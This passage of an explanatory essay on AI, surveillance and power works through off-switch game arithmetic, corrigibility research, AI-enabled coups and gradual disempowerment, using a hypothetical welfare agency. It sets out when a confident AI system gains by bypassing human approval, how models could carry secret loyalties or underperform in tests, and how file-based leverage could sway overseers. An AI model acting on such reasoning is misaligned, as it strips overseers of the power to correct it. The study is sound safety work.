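Granovetter's crowd is unusually fragile because it has only one person at each threshold. If there are instead two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, ten random arrests stop the protest from spreading only about once in a hundred times. Otherwise, all 90 people who are still free join in. Police who know the thresholds can stop it with just two arrests. Knowledge gives police a much bigger advantage in this crowd than in Granovetter's, because someone else can nearly always fill the gap that a random arrest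 leaves.

The model leaves out the anger an arrest can cause. If news of the first arrest in Granovetter's crowd lowered everyone else's threshold by one, the person who had been waiting for one protester would now start alone, and the other 98 would follow. The police therefore do better if nobody recognises the arrest as political. Talgatova cites two studies, one her own, which found that disguised repression can reduce public support for dissidents more than open repression does. A detailed file makes the disguise easier because it may well contain an unpaid tax bill or a lapsed permit that the police can give as the reason for the arrest.

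The model also assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd, but real people may care more about whether their friends are going. And the police have to estimate the thresholds. The best guide is probably a record of who turned up early last time, which facial recognition can provide.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 purchases from facial-recognition firms by police and other security bodies. They compared the two sets of data by quarter and by prefecture, a level of local government below the province.

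Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They had risen only slightly before the unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy the most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, the economists predicted how much unrest a prefecture would have from its local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. The economists checked whether the predicted unrest was less likely to happen where the police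 already had more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, but the standard error is large and implies a range from almost no reduction to about half. AI and cameras together cut the weather's effect by at least half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference either, so the result is probably not just a sign of better-run local government.

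The paper's other main finding is that these contracts helped the firms innovate. The economists looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, such a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest generally gained less. The security contractors were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that the contractors' success held back other firms.

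One likely reason is that the contracts give firms access to government data, which they can use to develop other products. This creates a feedback loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the sales help firms improve it, and the improved AI helps the police control unrest. People who resist control may therefore prompt firms to develop better tools for controlling them, which other governments can also buy.

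The study covers one technology in one country. China already had censors and a large police force, so a weaker state might get less from the same software. The economists could not assign AI to prefectures at random, and the places that bought a lot of it may have differed in ways the study did not measure. They also counted unrest using news reports, and China censors news. If police with better technology also kept more protests out of the news, they would appear more effective than they were. The economists reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that their own counts are similar to those from Radio Free Asia. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

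The figures also cannot show why unrest fell. The police may have identified organisers early, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them.

### Rewarding and punishing the right people

Fear of punishment keeps people at home only if staying at home makes them safer. Suppose that being detained would cost someone a loss of L, in wages, freedom or health. The deterrent against protesting is

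L × (chance of detention if they protest − chance if they stay at home)

If the police detain a tenth of the town at random, the chance of being detained is 10 per cent whether or not someone stays at home, so the deterrent is zero. With the 99 per cent test from the earlier example, the chance is 99 per cent for someone who goes out and 1 per cent for someone who stays at home, so staying at home avoids nearly all of the risk. An inaccurate test may be enough for a government that locks up everyone it flags, but to deter the people it leaves free, the government needs a test that is accurate, or at least one the public believes is accurate.

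Rewards are also cheaper when the government knows who should get them. Suppose a government is worried about 1,000 of a city's million residents but doesn't know who they are. It might try to keep them content by spending an extra $50 a year per resident on clinics and roads, which would cost $50 million. If it could identify the 1,000, it could instead pay each of them $5,000, or $5 million in total. The other 999,000 residents would lose the extra services without having done anything.

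Governments can also use the knowledge to punish. In Xu's comparison of Chinese counties, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, local governments with digital surveillance shifted from providing public goods towards making arrests. Surveillance can therefore harm even people the police have no interest in, through the loss of public goods. Xu's study and *AI-tocracy* are more convincing together because they measure different things. But both are about China, so neither shows that a government with competitive elections would make the same choice.

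The welfare agency's penalty for complaining deters claimants without the police, but only because they have heard about it. The agency can still truthfully say that it has never threatened a claimant.

### Leverage over the people who could stop the actor

An actor that wants to avoid correction may need to influence only a few people. Suppose the welfare committee has eleven members and is about to vote six to five for an inquiry into the agency. If one of the six changes sides, there will be no inquiry. The agency holds the tax returns, prescriptions and police reports of all six. If each of them has a 20 per cent chance of having something in those records that they would change their vote to keep private (a made-up number), the chance that at least one does is

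1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

With a majority of eight to three, the agency would need to change three of the eight votes, and its chance of doing so would fall to about 20 per cent. A broad majority is therefore a fairly good defence against this kind of pressure.

The agency may not have to threaten anyone explicitly. If the director remarks on how carefully the agency protects members' records, a member who remembers what is in their file might take it as a threat. Favours can work too, for instance if a member's mother is waiting for a place in a care home that the agency funds. The same methods could work on a judge or an auditor.

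Journalists are vulnerable through their sources. If an agency employee describes the scoring rules on an anonymous forum, the agency could try to identify the account's owner with the methods Lermen and colleagues tested, at a few dollars per attempt. It could then dismiss the employee for some other stated reason, without acting against the journalist. Other staff would notice and stop calling the journalist.

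There is little systematic evidence on how often blackmail happens, because when it succeeds both sides have a reason to keep quiet. The files that J. Edgar Hoover's FBI kept on politicians are the best-known American example. Talgatova says that autocrats need credible information about the intentions of elites, and that surveillance helps autocrats anticipate disloyalty. She also cites research by Beazer and colleagues on Russia, where private media firms were especially likely to drop advertisements that criticised the government or called on people to mobilise, even without explicit orders. This shows that people who could act as a check may restrain themselves, but those firms may have feared regulators rather than anything in a personal file.

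Blackmail can also backfire, since the target may record the conversation and publish it. If each member the agency approached had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, approaching three would carry a 27 per cent risk of a scandal much worse than the original inquiry.

### How persuasive AI is

Persuasion is less risky for the agency, because arguing with a committee member is legal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the position, without being told which it was. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with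 an AI about something non-political.

The table gives the average shift towards the position, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
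| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Told to persuade by providing information | about 13 |

The best people in every human group except the ordinary members of the public could win prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations that contained more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

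In the fourth experiment, AI competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they received another £1.

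### What personal data adds

These experiments compared AI with people, rather than AI that had personal data with AI that didn't, so they can't show how much the data would have added. The AI had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined, which suggests that much the same approach works on most kinds of people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that directly tested whether personal data makes a model more persuasive. In these experiments, 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The researchers also trained some models on data that included these and nine further facts about each person, such as age and party. On average,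 personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

Other studies have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without the data. But both the persuader and the data differed in that comparison, so it can't show how much the data contributed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which printed health advice changed behaviour more when it was tailored to the reader.

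Tailoring an appeal can also make it less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an actor that misjudges people may do better with generic appeals.

The largest direct test therefore weakens the claim that knowing people helps an actor persuade them. If personal data adds only about half a point to a shift of roughly ten, a company with a good model and no files could persuade people almost as well as a state with files on everyone. Persuasive AI could still give its owner a great deal of power, but mainly through the model and access to an audience rather than through personal data.

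However, the welfare agency knows much more than a few demographic facts and a stated opinion, and an assistant could also learn more than that from two years of conversations. More intimate data might have more effect. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it secretly received these measurements and 2.33 when it received none. Across the whole study, including conversations after the researchers disclosed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations where it had the measurements and 12 of the 46 where it did not.

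This study is very small, and it didn't test the measurements alone. When the chatbot received them, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions in those conversations, so the new style might have been more persuasive even without the data.

Personal data could also affect how often people talk to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Evidence on whether personalisation attracts users is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes one study in which users preferred models trained on their own preferences, and another in which access to past chats did not make an AI more enjoyable to use.

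Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour such as signing petitions. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in one study it was the least effective way to change behaviour.

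The agency's files may be more useful for choosing whom to persuade. The agency could use them to guess which committee member is undecided, and an AI that knows nothing about that member's private life could then argue against an inquiry. Among people in the 2026 experiments who had opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. The effect would not have to last, because the committee votes on a single day. But members have staff and colleagues who would argue the other side, so they would probably be harder to persuade than paid volunteers in an online chat.

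## Why an AI system that knows people better may have less reason to accept correction

In the last example, the welfare agency tried to prevent an inquiry to protect itself. An AI system could resist its overseers because it wants to help people and expects the overseers to stop it. Suppose the agency installs a system whose only aim is to do what is best for claimants. Before the system changes someone's payment, it can ask an official, who can stop the change. Its reason to ask depends on how sure it is that the change is good and how often it thinks the official is wrong.

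### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice as a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain of U, the value of its planned act to them. It can act at once and bypass the switch, which gives the person U; switch itself off, which gives them 0; or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

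A person who never makes mistakes allows the act only if its value, U, is positive, so the average value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average under the robot's probabilities for U. If the robot decides alone, it can only compare the act's average value with zero, so it gets max(E[U], 0). That is never more than the value of waiting, because the person can stop the act exactly when it would do harm.

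Suppose a change to a claimant's payment is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the agency's system is 60 per cent confident that the change is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for an official to review the change is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the official stops it if it is bad. At 99 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. The system still has a reason to wait, but the benefit of waiting has fallen from 4 to 0.1.

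The result depends on the system treating the official's veto as evidence that the change is bad. If it treated the veto as a random event, like a power cut, it would learn nothing from it and have no reason to wait.

### When the official makes mistakes

Now suppose the official makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, whether the change is good or bad. Call the system's confidence p and the official's error rate e. The official allows a share 1 − e of the good changes and, by mistake, a share e of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

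10 × [p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e] = 10(p − e)

Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which simplifies to

p < 1 − e

With a 5 per cent error rate, the system therefore prefers not to ask once it is more than 95 per cent confident.

| Confidence that the change is good | Acting at once | Waiting, official never errs | Waiting, official errs 5% of the time |
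|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99 per cent confidence, the system expects 10 of every 1,000 changes to be bad. The official would stop nine or ten of those, but would also block about 50 of the 990 good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines good shutdown behaviour relative to the circumstances.

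As the system learns more about claimants, its confidence rises towards the threshold at which it would act without waiting for an official. In the scenario, that threshold also falls, because the overseers are losing the means to judge. An official who can open files and phone claimants might be wrong 2 per cent of the time, and one who sees only the agency's summaries might be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A system that is 90 per cent confident would wait for the well-informed official, because waiting is worth 8.8 and acting is worth 8. It would act without waiting for the badly informed official, because waiting would then be worth only 6.

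High stakes give the system more reason to defer to people. If a bad change would cost the claimant 1,000 instead of 10, the system would prefer to wait until it was about 99.95 per cent confident. People may also be more careful when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model of human error. The system therefore has most reason to bypass people in small, routine decisions, which make up most of a welfare agency's work.

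The constant error rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but the result doesn't depend on it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Designers could try to keep a system less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system more likely to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company selling such a system would be under pressure to let it become more confident.

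### Learning first and deciding later

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. The agency's system has many other sources, including claimants' letters and rent records.

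The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. The essay *updated deference* gives the argument. A system unsure of its goal defers because people know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it could do better by learning this from people and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before then.

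Suppose the agency's system is 60 per cent confident in the change today, but expects that a month of observing claimants would let it tell good changes from bad with an error rate of 1 per cent. By the same formula, and assuming the delay loses no value, avoiding the official and deciding later is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.01) = 5.9, and waiting for the official is worth 5.5. The system therefore has a reason to keep the official away from the switch while it is still unsure about the change.

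A designer might try to prevent this by making the system assume that human behaviour reveals nothing about its goal. The system would then have no reason to respond when people press a switch, because that is human behaviour too.

*updated deference* accepts that none of this would matter if the system were sure to end up with the right goal, because people could then safely leave it alone. But according to the essay, nobody knows how to specify a starting point from which learning would reliably lead to that goal.

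### A system that learns the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can defeat a system's uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to learn what a person wants. In Carey's example, the person is equally likely to be in either of two situations, and only the person knows which. A risky action gives them +2 in one situation and −50 in the other, while a safe action gives +1 in both.

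In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the system value the disaster at +54 instead of −50. The system is still uncertain about the person's situation and still pays attention to what they say. But the risky action now looks better in both situations, so nothing the person says about their situation can change the system's choice. The error leads to disaster in half of those cases, or 5 per cent of all cases. These disasters lower the person's average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up.

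Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey. Carey then considers a system whose code forces it to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any system that does something else. This policy earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can bypass the point where the switch works, it does, and the losses return.

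The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds, but it assumes the system has an accurate idea of what people might want. Carey points out that an off switch is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed. He therefore recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

The welfare agency's system could go wrong in a similar way if, like the agency's managers, it took fewer complaints to mean a better service. It would learn from millions of cases that harsher letters reduce complaints, and become very confident that the letters help people. More data would only make it more confident. If an official objected, it would correctly conclude that the official knew less than it did about preventing complaints.

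### A system that really does know better

A defender of the system could reply that it should sometimes ignore the official, and within the game this is correct. If the system's 99 per cent confidence is justified, 1,000 changes are worth 9,800 when it acts alone and 9,400 when it waits for an official who errs 5 per cent of the time. The difference represents claimants who would have gone without money they needed.

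Outside the game, people have to find out whether the system's confidence is justified. Suppose it reports 99 per cent confidence but is right only 60 per cent of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4. In fact acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5, so people lose 3.5 per decision when it acts without waiting. If its confidence were justified, they would gain 0.4. People who can't tell whether the confidence is justified should therefore prefer a system that always waits if they put the chance that it is misplaced above about one in ten.

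An audit could show with little work whether the system's confidence is justified. Among 100 past changes, the committee would expect to find one bad change if it was and about 40 if it was not. Without an audit, the committee would see the same reported confidence and the same stated reason for not asking in both cases. The committee could look at test results instead, but a system that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might do well only in tests.

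The faulty system also cannot be relied on to discover its own mistake. Complaints are falling, so by its own measure its decisions are turning out well, and it no longer consults the official who could have pointed out the problem.

### When each side has private information

So far the official has known whether a change is good, apart from occasional mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that when the person and the AI each know something the other does not, the AI can have a reason not to ask, even if both want the same result and the person reasons perfectly.

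In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version (legacy) or the new one (modern). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table gives the value of running it for each combination.

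| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which type of code it has. Her best policy is to approve if she has the new system and refuse if she has the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so she approves it only if she has the new system. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

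The scenario is closest to the extreme cases that Garber and colleagues analyze. They prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, but never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. It also never needs to defer if the person can tell it everything they know, and someone who confides in an AI assistant for years does roughly that.

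Giving people more information can make the AI ask them less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. The assistant's best policy is then always to ask, and the average result is 1. When she can see the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to about 1.33. Because the assistant asks only about the other type, she can tell which type she is approving, and the full version number lets her make good use of that.

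The user in this example is better off with more information, even though the assistant asks her less. This shows that how often a system asks for permission is a poor measure of how well people control it. The example doesn't justify keeping overseers ignorant, because Garber and colleagues prove that the benefit of more information holds generally as long as both sides follow the best joint policy.

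People may also fail to work out what a request implies. If the user doesn't take into account that the assistant chose to ask, giving her more information can make the outcome worse. The assistant may then have a reason to prefer that she knows less, even though it shares her goals. This is troubling for the welfare committee, which depends on the agency for its information.

In these deliberately simple examples, the game lasts one round and asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also explain why it might matter that an AI avoids shutdown even when doing so produces the highest score in the game. The score may leave out some things people care about, possibly including the ability to stop the system.

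### Building in acceptance of correction

Other researchers have tried to design systems that accept correction however confident they are. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what this would require. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

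They found this hard to achieve even for a single shutdown button. If the system gets too small a reward for shutting down when someone presses the button, it has a reason to stop them from pressing it. If the reward is too large, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing something harmful. Penalties for deception encourage it to look for forms of deception that they don't cover.

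A more careful proposal, utility indifference, gives the system exactly as much value for shutting down as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. In simple cases, the system then gains nothing by trying to prevent a shutdown. But it also won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that machines it builds obey the button.

The compensation can also lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the system values a coin toss at 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could build a device that presses the system's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for shutting down would be 10. With the device, the system expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds it.

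*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down, so that it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. The main difficulty, which Soares and colleagues identified, is that the system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already aims at what is good for people, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal.

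Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five aims in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights on the higher aims are so large that no success at the task can make up for violating them. In the welfare example, the system might lose 100 points for acting without approval, far more than the 0.4 it could gain by acting alone. Nayebi proves that such a system waits no matter how the private information is divided, even if the person makes mistakes, which avoids the problems Garber and colleagues found.

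The drawback is that a system which really does know better gives up that 0.4 every time. The proof also requires training to instil the five aims accurately, and the risk of failure grows in proportion to the errors. If someone tampers with a system, no general method can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

A corrigible system can still do harm if the people in charge of it make poor decisions. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit on average assumes that the overseer stops the system whenever their information suggests that stopping is better. Approving one change a year for each of nine million households, at five minutes per approval, would occupy about 375 officials. The agency could afford them, but with only five minutes and the system's own summary, they may approve almost everything, in which case requiring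 their approval would not make the system any easier to correct.

### What this means for present models

Developers don't build today's AI models as players of the off-switch game. A large language model learns from text and then from feedback on its answers. Nayebi points out that this feedback combines every rule the model should follow into one learned score. The model contains no explicit estimate of U, and nobody has programmed it to stop asking at 95 per cent confidence. The theory therefore can't predict how likely a particular model is to resist shutdown.

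Training might also produce deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable trait. Researchers can test how models respond to shutdown without settling the theory, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of AI agents' work into such tests.

Under this theory, a company cannot establish that its system will accept correction just by arguing that the system is unsure what people want. The threshold implies that this reason for accepting correction weakens as the system learns, and Carey's example shows that it can be missing from the start. The company would have to show that the system's confidence is justified, and keep checking as the system learned more. The same reasoning applies to a human director who is convinced that he understands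 claimants better than the committee does.

Researchers could also test whether current models behave as the theory predicts. They could give a model the same task many times, varying how much it knows about the user and how often a simulated overseer has been wrong, and count how often the model asks for approval. If the rate stayed the same, the model's deference would probably be a habit from training. If the rate fell as the model knew more about the user, or as the overseer's record got worse, developers would have reason to expect future models that know more about people to ask even less often.

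## What makes the situation hard to reverse

Officials can still overrule a system that has stopped asking for their approval, and they get another chance every year. How much those chances help depends on how quickly they shrink. A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate this.

To correct the welfare agency in a given year, the committee has to detect the problem, agree to act, and succeed. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the problem, a 50 per cent chance of then agreeing to act, and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if it acts. The chance of correction that year is

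0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20 per cent

If the chance of correction stays at 20 per cent a year, the agency has about a 99 per cent chance of being corrected within 21 years (1 − 0.8²¹).

Now suppose each of the three factors falls by a tenth every year. The chance of correction then shrinks by a factor of 0.9³ = 0.729 a year, from 20 per cent to 14.6 per cent in the second year and less than 1 per cent in the eleventh. The chance that correction never comes is

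(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.729) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.729²) × … ≈ 46 per cent

The committee has a 47 per cent chance of correcting the agency in the first five years, and about an 8 per cent chance of doing so at any time after that.

Keeping even one factor steady helps, and it makes no difference which one:

| Factors that fall by a tenth each year | Chance that correction never comes |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
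| One | 12 per cent |
| Two | 33 per cent |
| All three | 46 per cent |

The model overstates the chance of reversal by treating each year as independent. A committee that missed the problem this year because it saw only summaries will probably miss it next year for the same reason. But the model also understates that chance by leaving out events such as a scandal or an election, which can raise the factors again.

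### An actor that needs fewer people

A director who wants to do something improper usually needs staff to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. Suppose an order has to pass through 100 officials, each with a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If automation reduces the number of officials to five, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

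*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines what happens when a whole state can run this way. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can withhold their help. The report identifies three risk factors that could free a leader from this dependence.

An AI workforce that is loyal to an institution's leaders can make the situation hard to reverse. This can happen without anyone intending a coup. In one of the report's invented examples, an army facing a dangerous rival replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders that soldiers might have refused.

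Another obstacle is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. By the time an army tests a model before buying it, the systems that designed the model may have put great effort into making sure it passes. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed because the work would involve too many people, but that protection disappears if AI does the work.

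The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. If many groups have such systems, they can keep one another in check. But rising costs could leave only a few developers, and each might restrict its most dangerous models to a handful of senior people. Those people could also hide what the models can do, for example by telling a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests.

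AI systems that openly obey one person, AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, and exclusive access to the best models can reinforce one another. A company head whose research systems openly obey him can use them to make other AI systems secretly loyal to him, and exclusive access to the best models makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find. After a coup, strikes would have less effect because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him.

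All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out. AI systems' loyalties, open or secret, also matter much less until armies and governments use such systems widely. But full automation may not be necessary, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Replacing officials with copies of one model can also make it harder for a leader to get illegal orders carried out. A hundred officials will include some who would obey, and he can look for them. If the model's developers have successfully trained it to refuse such orders, all hundred copies will refuse. Automation therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on who trains the model and who can check the training.

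### A society that cannot do without the actor

The risk of stopping payments can keep the committee from acting on what it knows, and that risk grows with time. In the first year after automating its casework, the agency could have brought back its caseworkers and paid people by hand within a few weeks. Ten years later, building a replacement might take a year and a half. By then the committee is less likely to agree to act, even if it is no less likely to detect the problem.

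*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to society as a whole without a coup or any sudden jump in AI capabilities. The paper gives two reasons why economies and states now serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content.

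If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less. People will then have less power to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike does little harm to an employer that doesn't need the strikers. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. Without large-scale redistribution, much of that money would stop reaching households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

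Competition could drive this change even if few people wanted it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a state may fear falling behind its enemies. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving fewer people able to do those jobs when AI arrives.

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can become more independent of their citizens, partly by using the money to keep elites and the military loyal. This doesn't always happen. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also kept taxing its citizens.

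People might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People might also see little reason to object at first. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. But many governments did eventually regulate tobacco heavily, so the example also shows that correction is possible, even if it can be very slow.

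Another objection is that one part of society could protect people from another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and distribute the money. The paper argues that this would shift the problem to the state. Citizens who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than citizens whose taxes fund it, and the government gains leverage over the people it pays. The households that depend on the welfare agency are already in this position.

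The vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Governments court pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because they vote. But pensioners also live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if a government abandoned their parents. No country has yet tried to remain democratic when almost nobody's labour is needed.

The argument is more convincing about lost influence than about material ruin. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food or energy. The relative form could be enough to end self-government, while the absolute form requires further assumptions, such as that AI systems outbid people for land and energy and that no government steps in.

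### Allies who find out too late

A ruler's allies can often stop him more easily than the public can, because he can't stay in power without them, but they first have to know that he is cheating them. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, working paper 2009, final version 2013) models this problem in dictatorships.

In the model, a ruler lacks the power to govern alone, so he recruits allies and promises them a share of the benefits. No court can enforce the promise. The allies can punish him only by rebelling, and they can't see for themselves how much there is to share.

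Suppose a ruler shares oil money with his allies, and there is money to share in 80 per cent of years. When he says there is none this year, his allies can't tell bad luck from theft. If they rebel every time they go unpaid, and rebellions always succeed, even an honest ruler has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If they never rebel, he can keep everything. A council or party committee that regularly shows them the accounts solves the problem, because they then know when he has cheated and can rebel only in those cases.

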